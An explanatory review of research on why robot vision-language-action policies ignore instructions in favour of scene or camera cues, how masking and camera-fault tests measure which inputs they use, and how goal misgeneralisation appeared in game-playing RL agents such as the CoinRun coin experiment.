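The model with the higher standard score can also be the less robust one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested two models that learn to predict future images. FastWAM beat ImageWAM on standard LIBERO, 97.0% to 92.9%, but on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks FastWAM scored 55.3% and ImageWAM 65.3%.

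The highest scores come from systems that locate objects explicitly and plan with a large model. The agent in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) takes the steps of a task from a demonstration video but finds every object in its current camera images. It succeeded in 95.8% of a small LIBERO-Plus sample. New layouts were its weakest category at 88.2%, but there were so few trials that one more success would have brought that score level with several other categories. Singh and Kanjilal describe another such system, ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE came close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests. It also received depth measurements and object outlines. In one comparison, the most successful language models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 to prepare for each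 task.

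## Distractors and camera angles that override the instruction

A policy can also ignore its instruction if the scene alone reveals which task the demonstrator was doing. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three general-purpose policies, RT-1-X, Octo and OpenVLA, to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene that contained a Coke can. All three reached for the can instead. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separately collected datasets. The spoon task comes from one of these, Bridge, while picking up a Coke can occurs only in another, RT-1. The researchers describe the behaviour as consistent but give no counts. They did not identify the trigger, which could have been the can, the background or the type of robot.

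### One task for each camera

A second test used a real arm to isolate the effect of camera angle. The researchers fine-tuned pi-0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, seen only from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, seen only from the right. Both bags were always on the table, so either the instruction or the viewpoint was enough to identify which one to pick up.

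They then swapped the pairings, giving the policy the snack instruction with the left view and the tissue instruction with the right view. The policy succeeded in only 20% of these trials. Human raters watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score: 1 if the robot clearly did the task originally paired with the camera view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.6.

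### How combining datasets creates a shortcut

Xing and colleagues divide what a policy observes into task-relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and task-irrelevant factors $v$, such as the viewpoint. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on $v$. This can happen when $u$ and $v$ are correlated in the training data as a whole, even if they are independent within each of the datasets that make it up.

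Suppose a collection combines two datasets of 100 demonstrations each. In the first, 90% of the demonstrations use the left camera and 90% involve the tissue bag. In the second, both figures are 10%.

| Dataset | Left, tissue | Left, snack | Right, tissue | Right, snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Combined | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Within each dataset, the camera gives no information about which bag is the target. In the first dataset, the tissue bag is the target in 90% of demonstrations from each camera. But in the combined data, it is the target in 82% of demonstrations from the left camera and 18% of those from the right. A policy that ignored the instruction and chose by camera would pick the correct bag in 164 of the 200 demonstrations.

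The paper measures this link by the normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Here $H$ is a factor's entropy, its unpredictability in bits, and $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces the other's entropy. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.32 for the combined data above and 1 for the real-robot data, where each bag had its own camera.

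The main result covers two equally large datasets that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

$C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, the sum is 0 and the link between task and viewpoint is perfect. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, all equally common, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so the sum is 8 bits and $\bar I$ falls to 1/3.

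However, $I$ is always 1 bit in this case, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a demonstration came from. Adding tasks to each dataset makes the shortcut less useful, since the viewpoint then only narrows down the possible tasks. Adding viewpoints also lowers $\bar I$, but if the two datasets still have no viewpoints in common, a policy can predict the task from the viewpoint as accurately as before, so any benefit must come from the shortcut being harder to learn.

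A second result covers datasets that overlap. Let $O$ measure how much of each dataset consists of tasks and viewpoints that also occur in the other, from 0 for none to 4 for everything. The paper's upper limit on the link is then equivalent to

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-O}{(4-O)+C_{\text{diversity}}}$$

The formula is wrong in some cases. In the example above, both datasets contain both bags and both cameras, so $O$ is 4 and the formula requires $\bar I$ to be 0, but the actual value is 0.32. The proof drops terms that are zero only if each shared task or viewpoint is equally common in both datasets. Including every combination is therefore not enough to remove the link, because the proportions also matter.

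If the viewpoint and the instruction predict the task equally well, the policy could rely on either. Xing and colleagues suggest that it favours the one that differs more between datasets. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first gradient for each factor is proportional to its covariance with the action, so spreading a factor's values further apart increases its gradient. As with the state input, this argument applies less well to the Adam-type optimisers that researchers use than to plain gradient descent.

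*APT* (2026) explains why a policy may ignore the instruction whichever optimiser is used. If the image $v$ almost determines the instruction $\ell$, so that $H(\ell\mid v)\le\epsilon$, then the lowest loss a policy can reach from images alone is at most $\epsilon$ higher than with the instruction. When $\epsilon$ is small, training does little to make the policy use language. *LangForce* (2026) reports an example in which a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

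### How fragmented robot data are

To find out whether real data have this structure, Xing and colleagues examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of features, and measured the diversity of a dataset $D$ as

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the features of two random episodes and $t$ sets how similar two images must be to count as alike. The result is roughly the number of distinct scenes. If a dataset contained ten very different scenes equally often, with identical images within each, the score would be about 10. A companion measure, disparity, applies the same formula to pairs of episodes from different datasets.

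The robot datasets were much less diverse than common image datasets, and they formed separate clusters, while the image datasets overlapped. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one dataset. The instructions were more alike across datasets than the images were, which fits the explanation of why policies favour visual cues. These measurements show that the conditions for a shortcut exist, but they don't show which shortcuts the policies learned.

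### Varying diversity in simulation

The researchers then controlled these properties in LIBERO-Spatial. They built pairs of datasets with 200 demonstrations per task, gave each set of bowl positions its own range of camera angles, and tested the policies with the pairings swapped. They varied the width of each range, the distance between the two ranges, the number of bowl positions (one to five per dataset) and how much the two datasets' bowl positions were mixed on the table.

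The experiments tested Diffusion Policy, pi-0 and MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA. In general, more diversity within each of the two datasets and less distance between them weakened the shortcut. As conditions improved, each policy first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to succeed. Varying the bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it receives no instruction.

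Each scene contained only one bowl, so the policies could have found it without using the instruction. When they went to the wrong place, they ignored the visible bowl as well as the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that a viewpoint can override both, but unlike the test with two bags, it doesn't isolate failures to follow language.

When each task had its own viewpoint, increasing viewpoint diversity from two viewpoints to ten reduced MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings to zero, because every new viewpoint identified a task.

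### Different models trained on the same data

Data are only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the viewpoint experiment with more models and two tasks, counting a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location. They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing, in which an extra network is trained to identify the task from the image features while the image-processing part of the policy is trained to prevent this. The visual cue keeps changing, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. The table gives the results before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

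| Model | Shortcut, swapped pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Success, familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| pi-0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| pi-0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Before scrubbing, pi-0 and pi-0.5 followed the viewpoint almost every time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it succeeded in only 10% of swapped trials, so avoiding the shortcut was not enough to do the task.

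Scrubbing failed in one of pi-0.5's three runs, where the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. Gerigk and colleagues also tuned the strength of scrubbing for each model using its results on swapped pairings. This requires knowing which cue is misleading, so the gains may be smaller in practice. All the tests involved only two tasks.

### Bridging data and edited images

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies on the policy trained with one bag per camera. The first, bridging data, added demonstrations with a third object seen from both cameras. The second used an image-generating model to redraw every training image from the other camera's position.

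| Training data | Shortcut score | Success, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With redrawn viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

Each condition had ten trials. If each success rate averages the two swapped pairings, a difference as large as the one between 20% and 55% would occur by chance about one time in 20, and the statistical evidence for the third object's result is much stronger.

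Adding the third object worked even though each bag still appeared with only one camera. The policy could have fitted all the data with the rule "if the instruction names the third object, fetch it; otherwise choose by camera". It apparently learned to use the instruction for all three objects instead, which the theory does not predict. If all combinations were equally common, $\bar I$ would fall from 1 to 0.4, which is still a substantial link. The policy may also have improved simply because it had more demonstrations. Training another policy on the same number of additional demonstrations of the old pairings would have been a useful control.

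Another experiment used a pi-0 policy that had learned to fetch a banana seen from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon seen from the right without one. The researchers' software cut each fruit out of the images, filled in the background, pasted the other fruit in its place and put the original elsewhere as a distractor. This reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. In a simulation with scenes from Bridge and RT-1, a simpler version of the editing, applied to pi-0's training images, reduced the score from 1.0 to 0.68.

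### Directing the policy's attention

Collecting or editing data requires some idea of which cue is misleading. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead mark what is relevant. They trained a small network on human-labelled robot videos to predict a mask from an image and an instruction. The mask gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1, with high values over the robot and the objects the task needs.

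While fine-tuning a policy, they add a loss that compares its attention with the mask. If $\bar a_i$ is the policy's average attention to image patch $i$ and $w_i$ is the mask's average value there, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AFP}}=\sum_i\left(\frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_j\bar a_j}-\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2$$

When this loss would push the policy's parameters in a direction that worsens its actions, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. It did this in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without this correction. The finished policy runs without the mask network.

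The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks. The policies trained on 500 demonstrations of each, and the altered scenes contained three to five irrelevant objects in random places. These are the average success rates, with Motus being a policy built on a model that predicts future images:

| Policy | Usual scenes | Usual scenes, with masks | Distractors | Distractors, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
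| SmolVLA | 78% | 82% | 34% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 65% | 27% | 50% |
| pi-0.5 | 83% | 88% | 41% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 89% | 53% | 79% |

On five real tasks, the masks raised pi-0.5's average success rate from 27% to 53% with distractors such as spare furniture parts or socks, and from 60% to 69% without them. The policy's attention also matched human labels much better, but the success rates are better evidence because the training optimises attention directly. A comparison with policies trained on randomly added distractors would show whether the masks are worth the effort of labelling.

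None of these tests changed the instruction, so they show that a policy resists clutter, not that it follows language. In the experiment with two bags, the mask would cover the tissue bag whenever the view came from the left, so a policy could match the mask perfectly by learning which bag goes with which camera. Gerigk and colleagues also found that controlling attention is not always enough. They penalised attention to the image until language accounted for over 90% of their measure of influence on the action, but pi-0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of swapped trials.

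### How often policies do the scene's usual task

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested whether policies ignore the instruction across LIBERO's scenes. They gave the policies new, feasible instructions in each scene and recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, the object from the task demonstrated there, or both. They also ran the standard tasks with no instruction.

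| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task | Standard tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| pi-0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |
| pi-0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |

Competition from the usual object caused some of the failures. When the researchers removed that object in one set of tests, the average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. Some failures would have occurred anyway because the requested tasks were unfamiliar. In LIBERO-Goal, where every task shares the same scene, all three policies succeeded in about 10% of trials or fewer when given no instruction.

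A grasp of the usual object does not always mean that the policy ignored the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used LIBERO-Object scenes in which they could distinguish the place of the scene's usual target from the place where the requested object had stood in training. They recorded where the gripper first closed:

| Policy | Trials | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's place in training | Requested object |
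|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| pi-0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| pi-0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| pi-0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three policies mostly followed the scene. The three pi models responded to the instruction, but they went to where the requested object had been during training instead of finding it in the scene. This could explain some of the cases in which policies appeared to ignore language in Fang and colleagues' results. LIBERO-Object's targets occupy only two places, so a policy that goes to the requested object's training position will sometimes reach the scene's usual target instead. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that changing the instruction often led policies to perform other demonstrated behaviours, even when these did not satisfy the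 request.

Zhang and colleagues studied how the instruction affects pi-0.5's actions in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another. With the unaltered policy, the gripper closed first on the requested object in 29 of 200 trials. This rose to 64 when they blocked the action-generating part from reading the instruction directly, and fell to zero when they blocked the image features from using the instruction. The instruction therefore helped the policy find the object through the image features, but reading it directly also drew the gripper to the position learned in training. Strengthening the first effect and suppressing the second while the policy ran, without retraining, raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on the full set of LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped positions.

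### When more data help

As in the earlier one-dimensional example, extra demonstrations can weaken a link between scene and task only if some of them pair the two differently, though a few of these can be enough. If 100 demonstrations pair the left camera with the tissue bag and 100 pair the right camera with the snack bag, adding ten of each missing pairing reduces $\bar I$ from 1 to 0.56. Choosing the bag by camera would still be correct in 91% of demonstrations.

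Even two demonstrations of each alternative task in a scene can greatly improve a policy's success on those tasks. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and up to two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one each and 22 of 40 with two each. The extra demonstrations also taught the policy how to do those tasks, so better use of language may account for only part of the gain.

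More varied training data also helps policies handle new camera angles. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), success from new viewpoints rose from 27% to 43% when static training environments increased from 100 to 10,000. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 altered versions of each situation raised success from 38% to 48%.

Making the instruction necessary in training does not guarantee that a policy will follow new instructions. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built scenes that each allow 4 to 16 tasks. Knowing the scene leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. On the spatial tasks, Pi-0.5 scored 99.1% for choosing the right target in familiar layouts, but 45.5% after objects swapped places. Pi-0 fell from 98.2% to zero.

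In a separate set of tasks about colour, size and shape, Guo and colleagues doubled the number of demonstrations per task from 25 to 50. Pi-0.5's score for choosing the right target rose from 88.4% to 93.6% on familiar instructions and from 33.5% to 37.8% on new combinations of familiar words. The gap stayed at about 55 points. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts.

Adding demonstrations of new instructions in unchanged layouts helped less when training covered many tasks. In *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026), success on the new instructions rose from zero to 90% with training on a single task, but only to 28% with training on many.

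## Covered cameras: which parts of the image policies use

A policy that responds to the scene instead of its instruction may use only a small part of the camera images. Two studies from September 2026 tested this by hiding parts of the images while the robot worked.

In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), researchers ran six models on 40 LIBERO tasks. Three were VLAs and three (FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM) were models that also predict how the scene will change. The researchers covered between 25% and 100% of the target object or of its receptacle, such as a basket or plate, sometimes for only part of the task. In a third condition, they covered interaction cues, meaning the gripper, the area where it touches the object, or the area where the object will be placed. These are the average success rates:

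| Model | Nothing covered | Target | Receptacle | Interaction cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 91.3% | 54.3% | 16.2% |
| pi-0 | 92.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 71.6% |
| pi-0.5 | 97.2% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 47.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 69.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 84.7% | 96.8% | 70.4% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 69.1% |

Covering the gripper reduced success the most in all six models, so success with only the gripper covered was no higher than the value in the last column.

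Briefly replacing whole images with black or noise did less harm during the grasp, perhaps because the hand was already in place, than while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or about to put it down. OpenVLA-OFT was most sensitive early in the task, while pi-0 and LaWAM were most sensitive after the grasp.

### A covered object may still be visible

The researchers think the models coped without seeing the target because they had learned where it usually stands. In another test that supports this, they moved the target and put a different object in its usual place, and success fell to 22% for pi-0.5 and 4% for OpenVLA-OFT. But a patch over an object can also show the models where the object is.

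Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared different ways of hiding the same region. Painting it in the background colour makes the object more or less disappear, while painting it black can leave a silhouette. These are the success rates averaged over LIBERO's four suites:

| Policy | Nothing hidden | Target, background colour | Target, black | Gripper, background colour | Gripper, black |
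|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 86.6% | 10.2% | 40.8% | 33.7% | 79.9% |
| OpenVLA | 69.5% | 21.8% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 60.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 36.0% | 48.9% | 93.1% | 94.6% |

Success could depend on the choice of colour. In LIBERO-Object, pi-0.5 succeeded in 3.2% of trials with the gripper painted in the background colour and in 97.4% with it painted black.

Hiding the target harmed pi-0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT more than hiding the gripper did, the opposite of the result in *LIBERO-VPro*. The results differ most for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded at most 16% of the time without a visible gripper in *LIBERO-VPro* and at least 93% in the other study. Partial and temporary masks could explain why covering the target did so little harm in *LIBERO-VPro*, but not why covering the gripper did so much. The finding that policies need to see the gripper more than the target therefore depends on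 how researchers hide each one.

### Dark cameras and frozen cameras

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, simulated two camera faults. In a blackout, the policy receives a black image. In a freeze, it keeps receiving the image captured when the fault began. They trained pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with and without a state input (the hand's position and orientation and the positions of the two fingers), then made either the outside camera or the wrist camera fail from the start of each episode. Each success rate comes from 450 episodes in three LIBERO suites.

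| Policy | No fault | Outside camera black | Wrist camera black | Outside camera frozen | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 with state | 93.1% | 28.9% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| pi-0.5 without state | 94.4% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with state | 98.7% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without state | 97.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

The state reading made almost no difference when there was no fault. It helped in a blackout, especially when the outside camera failed, but helped much less in a freeze, even though it stayed correct while the image became outdated.

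A frozen image is familiar, so the policy acts as usual at first. For the policies with a state input, movement commands during a wrist freeze pointed in almost the same direction as normal ones over the first 20 steps (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99). By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was about zero. The image still showed the hand in its starting position, so a policy guided by it would keep commanding a movement the robot had already made. Freezes also disturbed the scene more than black images did. With pi-0.5 and a state input, the robot displaced other objects in 42.7% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes when the wrist image was frozen, compared with 5.3% when it was black.

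The state input also helped the robot keep hold of objects. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, pi-0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with a state input and 28.7% without one. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7% and 42.7%. The finger readings probably indicated that the gripper was closed. The same kind of information led pi-0 to err when its gripper closed on nothing.

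In a test on a real WidowX arm, pi-0.5 had to put a block in a bowl. With the outside camera black, it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials if it had a state input and in none if it did not. With the wrist camera black, it always failed.

### Removing the robot from the picture

Suh and colleagues then used the simulator to make the robot or the objects invisible to one camera, which leaves no patch in the image. The invisible parts still moved and collided normally, and the other camera still showed everything. Each figure comes from 150 episodes in LIBERO-Spatial, and the "nothing" rows are for the comparison with a hidden robot.

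| Camera | Hidden from it | pi-0.5 with state | pi-0.5 without state | GR00T with state | GR00T without state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Nothing | 95.3% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Outside | Arm and palm of the gripper | 63.3% | 18.7% | 74.0% | 44.0% |
| Outside | Whole robot | 50.7% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Outside | Objects | 42.0% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Wrist | Nothing | 96.0% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.3% |
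| Wrist | Whole robot | 49.3% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Wrist | Objects | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hiding the robot from the outside camera cost pi-0.5 about 81 points without a state input and 45 points with one. Both versions saw the same strange picture of objects with no robot, so unfamiliarity alone can't easily explain the gap. The state must have supplied some of what the picture of the robot normally provides. (Each version comes from a single training run, so part of the gap could be chance differences in training.)

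The most useful information in the outside camera's image seems to be the gripper's location. When only the gripper's palm was visible in that image, pi-0.5 without state input still succeeded in 75.3% of episodes.

When the wrist camera did not show the objects, the state did not help, because it contains no information about them. The outside camera still showed the objects, but the policies could not use that view to complete the grasp.

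Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with painted images. OpenVLA, which has no state input, succeeded in 0.1% of trials with the whole robot painted in the background colour. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 77.9%, but it has a wrist camera as well as a state input, so the state input may not explain the whole difference.

### How an image reveals the arm's pose

Policies have long used the parts of the image that show the robot's own arm. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) describes an early system that learned to control a robot from camera images. Its network picked out points on the arm as well as on the target object.

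*PAIR* (2026) gives the geometry. Let $T_{BE}$ be the pose of the end-effector relative to the robot's base, which the state input reports, and $T_{BC}$ the pose of the camera relative to the base. The hand's appearance in the image depends largely on its pose relative to the camera:

$$T_{CE}=T_{BC}^{-1}\,T_{BE}$$

If the outside camera never moves, $T_{BC}$ is constant, and a policy can learn to recover $T_{BE}=T_{BC}\,T_{CE}$ from the hand's appearance. This learned conversion fails if someone moves the camera.

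With a wrist camera, $T_{CE}$ is the constant, because the camera is fixed to the hand. This means the camera's pose determines the hand's pose, as *UMIGen* (2025) notes. A policy that recognises a landmark in the wrist image, such as the edge of the table, could use it to locate the camera and therefore the hand.

An image usually gives a less precise estimate of a robot arm's configuration than the joint sensors do. Sheikholeslami and Bölöni (2025), in *Latent Representations for Visual Proprioception in Inexpensive Robots*, trained small networks to estimate the configuration from one image taken by a fixed, uncalibrated camera. They point out that the viewing angle can make the gripper's height hard to judge, even for a person, and that the gripper is sometimes hidden or out of view.

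Deleting the state input therefore does not force a policy to locate the object. The policy can still read the hand's position from the image and send the hand to a memorized position, as in rule B. This may be one reason why the raised-table policies of Zhao and colleagues did best with both the overhead camera and the state input removed. Because images can also show the arm's pose, vision and proprioception are not cleanly separate sources. Comparing policies with and without a state input tests whether a second, more precise source for the arm's pose helps.

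### Why a black image can exaggerate reliance

Like a zeroed state reading, a black image can hurt a policy's performance just because it is unfamiliar. This problem is well known in image classifiers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) showed that blacking out pixels pushes a classifier towards unrelated predictions and makes it worse at using the rest of the image. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant parts of a scan made a model predict "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

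Suh and colleagues measured this effect in the robot policy pi-0.5. When the outside camera went black, they replaced the features that the policy computed from the black image with average features from normal training images. Success rose from 34 to 97 of 150 episodes, even though the averages contain nothing about the current state of the scene. More than half of the original drop therefore did not come from losing the live view. Some of the recovery may have come from information in the averages about the usual layout. When the wrist camera went black, the same replacement raised success only from 35 to 36 episodes.

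They also trained pi-0.5 with the outside image blacked out in 20% of the examples. This raised its success rate with that camera black from 22% to 94%, so the live outside view is hardly necessary for these tasks. But the training also changed the policy, so the result does not show how much the original policy relied on that view.

In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) masked the gripper out of pi-0.5's wrist image both during training and when the robot ran. On real tasks, the policy scored 88.0% for progress towards the goal, against 89.3% for an unmasked version. In the simulated tests, by contrast, making the robot invisible to the wrist camera halved pi-0.5's success rate even with a state input. The robots and tasks differ, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that only the *Cloak* policy had learned to work without seeing its gripper. A drop in a masking test can therefore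 show that a particular policy learned to use the masked part of the image, but not that the task requires it.

### Why a small drop can hide reliance

Masking can also make an important input look useless, as it did with RageVLA's list of object positions. Suppose a policy has to close the gripper once the hand is low enough. Let $s=1$ if the state shows that the hand is low enough, and $v=1$ if the image does. Each is 0 otherwise, including when that input is masked. One policy closes the gripper if either input equals 1, and another uses only the image. The table shows what each policy does when the hand is low enough, except in the last row, where the inputs disagree.

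| Inputs | $s$ | $v$ | Policy that uses either input | Policy that uses only the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 | 1 | Closes | Closes |
| State masked | 0 | 1 | Closes | Closes |
| Image masked | 1 | 0 | Closes | Stays open |
| Both masked | 0 | 0 | Stays open | Stays open |
| State says low, image says high | 1 | 0 | Closes | Stays open |

Masking either input alone has no effect on the first policy, so testing one input at a time would suggest that it uses neither. Masking only the state also can't distinguish the two policies, although a false state reading would cause errors only in the first.

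Pi-0.5 without a state, for example, could apparently use either the fingers or the arm in the outside view when the other was hidden. Hiding the fingers raised success by 2 points, and hiding the arm without the gripper lowered it by 3. Hiding both lowered it by 19 points, far more than the drop of about 1 point expected from adding the two effects.

Conflict tests avoid the black patch by using ordinary images that disagree. Suh and colleagues gave the policy one camera image with the target in its original place and another with the target 3 cm away, and recorded the movement it predicted without carrying it out. They compared the change in that movement with the full change, which they measured by moving the target in both images. For pi-0.5 with a state input, when the hand was within 6 cm of the target, moving the target in the wrist image alone produced a median of 87% of the full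 change, and moving it in the outside image alone produced 3%. When the hand was 24 to 40 cm away, the figures were 61% and 38%. In these familiar scenes, pi-0.5 therefore adjusted its movements to the target's position, and it relied more on the outside camera when the hand was farther away.

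## A game agent that ran to the wall instead of the coin

A robot that reaches for an object's old position resembles a video-game agent that became the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. Its agents learned to collect reward by trial and error (reinforcement learning) instead of copying demonstrations. The paper's small networks and simple games are now mainly of historical interest, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain the idea.

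In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Software generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

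The training reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, going to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going to the coin.

### Random coins in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. They counted how often each agent reached the end of a level without getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced these failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so that they did not mistake poor play for pursuit of the wrong goal.

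Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. When they spread the training coins over the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The possible positions were 10% of the level apart, so the coin should have been short of the end in about two-thirds of levels. An agent that only ran right would have missed some of these coins, so training favoured going to the coin.

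### Reaching the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%.

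If the baseline played a similar number of levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance. But the baseline had no skill at avoiding hazards, so the trained agent may have survived longer and run into more coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

Making the coin invisible is a better control because the agent keeps its skills and loses only the sight of the coin. Shah and colleagues' original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, which suggests that seeing the coin had some influence on its behavior.

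### What the agents went to instead

In CoinRun, an agent that has learned to go right behaves the same as one that has learned to go to the wall, unless the wall is changed. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. This suggests that the agent had learned a direction, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as navigating to the coin's original location.

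The agent's training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two learned different things. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor went past that spot. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

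Three other experiments used mazes:

- **Cheese in the corner.** A mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the training cheese at random within a small area around the corner was not enough to prevent this. The failures became less common as the area grew, but location still influenced the agent until the area was quite large.
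- **Colour against shape.** An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the training reward did not distinguish colour from shape.
- **Keys and chests.** An agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

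### The conditions in the definition

Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learned model, however it was trained. The training feedback has to be correct, and three conditions have to hold in the new situation:

1. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal. "Capable" means that a little tuning, such as brief extra training, would make it do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch.
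2. The model's behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that people can view it as performing another task well without any tuning.

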